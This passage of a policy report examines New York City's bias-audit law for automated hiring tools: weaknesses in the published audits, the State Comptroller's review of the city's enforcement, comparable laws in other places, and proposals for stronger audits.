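Other audits used real data but didn't make clear which employers the data came from. Several employers' audits of tools from HireVue, a company that sells interview software, contained identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analysis. The rule on pooled data may permit this, but someone applying to JetBlue couldn't learn from the report how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants. Pooling can also hide disparities, as it did in the pymetrics records.

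Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. Under the law, each group is compared with the most selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had used a different group for comparison.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, a US research organisation, studied the law in late 2023 and interviewed people who carried out the audits. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors found it hard to get the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that companies acting in bad faith could select favourable evidence.

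### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

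The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They are unproven, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the sample can't show how many employers wrongly published nothing.

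The city had relied mainly on complaints to find employers who broke the law, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the helpline worked, few people would know enough to complain, because applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

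The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had hardly looked for any. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, use the city's technology experts and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. It would not research why it received so few complaints, set up other ways to find violations, or commit to fully investigating the potential violations in the review.

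Sources disagree about whether the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that it does not, while Timko and Schmidt report that it does but that the city has rarely used this power. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would presumably gain business from stricter enforcement.

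### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In November, the law firm advised companies to list any automated hiring tools they use and prepare for investigations. In an autumn speech, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports.

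This gives the department a better chance of finding violations, but it does not yet show that the department checks bias audits more thoroughly. Much of Levine's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

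The audit requirements have hardly changed. In July 2026, the city's rule page still listed only the rule that took effect in July 2023. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not amend Local Law 144.

### Rules elsewhere

Few other places have copied New York's bias audit requirement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) compares it with newer laws in Illinois and Connecticut, which impose other duties instead.

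| Place | Main duty on AI in hiring | Date | Independent bias audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Annual audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Enforced from July 2023 | Yes |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect; notice | January 2026 | No |
| Connecticut | Notice of the tool, its purpose and the data it uses | October 2027 | No |
| European Union | Duties for suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 | No |
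| United Kingdom | General equality and data protection law | In force | No |

Illinois comes closer than New York to banning discriminatory results. An employer there breaks the law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating, or if it uses zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. But nobody has to measure the effect in advance. As of June 2026, the state had also postponed its detailed rules on how to notify people.

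Connecticut encourages employers to test for bias but doesn't require it. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide a discrimination claim. Careful testing may therefore strengthen an employer's defence, though it may also uncover evidence that helps the claimant. California regulators are also increasing their scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

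The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Suppliers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but they can generally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them, to December 2027 for recruitment tools. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to have audits, as Gaebler and colleagues note, but those audits check compliance with that Act.

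UK law has no general requirement to commission a bias audit. An employer may need one in practice to find out whether its tool puts a group at a disadvantage, but it can put off the audit until someone brings a claim.

### Do compulsory audits protect applicants?

Supporters of compulsory audits can point to the disclosures under New York's law, which produced 116 audits in 16 months. About 60 of them disclosed at least one ratio below 0.8. Few employers have a reason to publish such a figure voluntarily if their competitors don't. Requiring every employer to publish removes the disadvantage of doing so alone, gives auditors a common set of calculations, and lets researchers compare the results. The calculations also take little work once someone has the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes software that Eticas, an audit company, built to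 automate them.

Employers can avoid that duty under New York's law by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. Those that publish audits take on a legal risk that competitors avoid by not publishing. This is an objection to the law's scope more than to compulsory audits, and a wider definition with proper checks would address much of it.

The objection that the law audits software but not people is harder to answer. Another public commenter on the draft rule argued that recruiters often glance at a CV for 10 seconds and record no reason for rejecting it, so nobody can audit them. If audits make software more trouble to use, some employers may return to manual screening, which is just as biased and less visible. An audit of the whole hiring process would cover both software and people, since selection rates can be calculated whoever makes the decision, but Local Law 144 doesn't clearly require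 one.

Critics argue that the audits mainly lend credibility to the tools. Soon after the law took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that it required companies to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not seem to report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor gave tools a verdict of "passed" even when race or sex was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

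The absence of failures could mean that the tools were good, that failing clients did not publish, or that the auditor was lenient. Readers of the reports can't tell which, and an applicant who sees the word "passed" may assume the tool was good. Outsiders discovered these weaknesses only because the law made employers publish figures, but finding them took researchers hundreds of hours, and an ordinary applicant would see only the verdict.

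The evidence so far suggests that the critics are largely right about New York. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think null compliance makes it impossible to find out. But most of the failures follow from how the law was designed and enforced: employers decide whether they are covered, nobody collects the reports, and the city did little checking. A law without those features might work better, though no place has yet tried one.

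### Proposals for better audits

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have carried out audits under the New York law, proposes that auditors check explicit criteria, as financial auditors do. Its "criterion audit" has three parts. The first is the disparate impact analysis that the law requires. The second covers governance, such as whether a named person is responsible for acting on a disparity. The third covers risk assessment, such as whether the company has considered how its tool could harm groups that the calculations leave out. The auditor collects evidence on each criterion and reports whether the company meets it.

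This would make audits more consistent and harder to pass with random numbers, if the criteria specify acceptable data. But an auditor can only check a tool against the written criteria. If those require the company to calculate its impact ratios but set no minimum, a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could meet them all. A legislature or regulator would still have to decide whether to set a minimum.

Accrediting auditors would address competence. An accreditation body could refuse recognition to auditors who test tools with invented scores, or withdraw it if they do so later. The UK's plan to build an assurance profession has a similar purpose. Accreditation would do less to reduce financial pressure, because qualified auditors still want to keep their clients. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors to companies, or by checking a random sample of finished audits against the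 original records.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. They also want earlier versions kept, because some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that each report be in a form that software can read, and give the tool's version number, the date the employer started using it and the period the data cover. A researcher could then tell whether a ratio improved because the supplier changed the tool or because the auditor used different data. Gerchick and colleagues also want audits to cover more protected characteristics than race and sex.

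A public collection would still miss employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them. A legislature could require these employers to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining how much weight they give it. The regulator could then check these statements, and an applicant who knew that one was inaccurate could report it.

Researchers also need more than summaries to answer some questions. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, needed records of each application to find the people whom every employer rejected. Giving approved researchers secure access to such records would protect applicants' privacy better than publishing them, and would let someone other than the company's chosen auditor decide what to look for.
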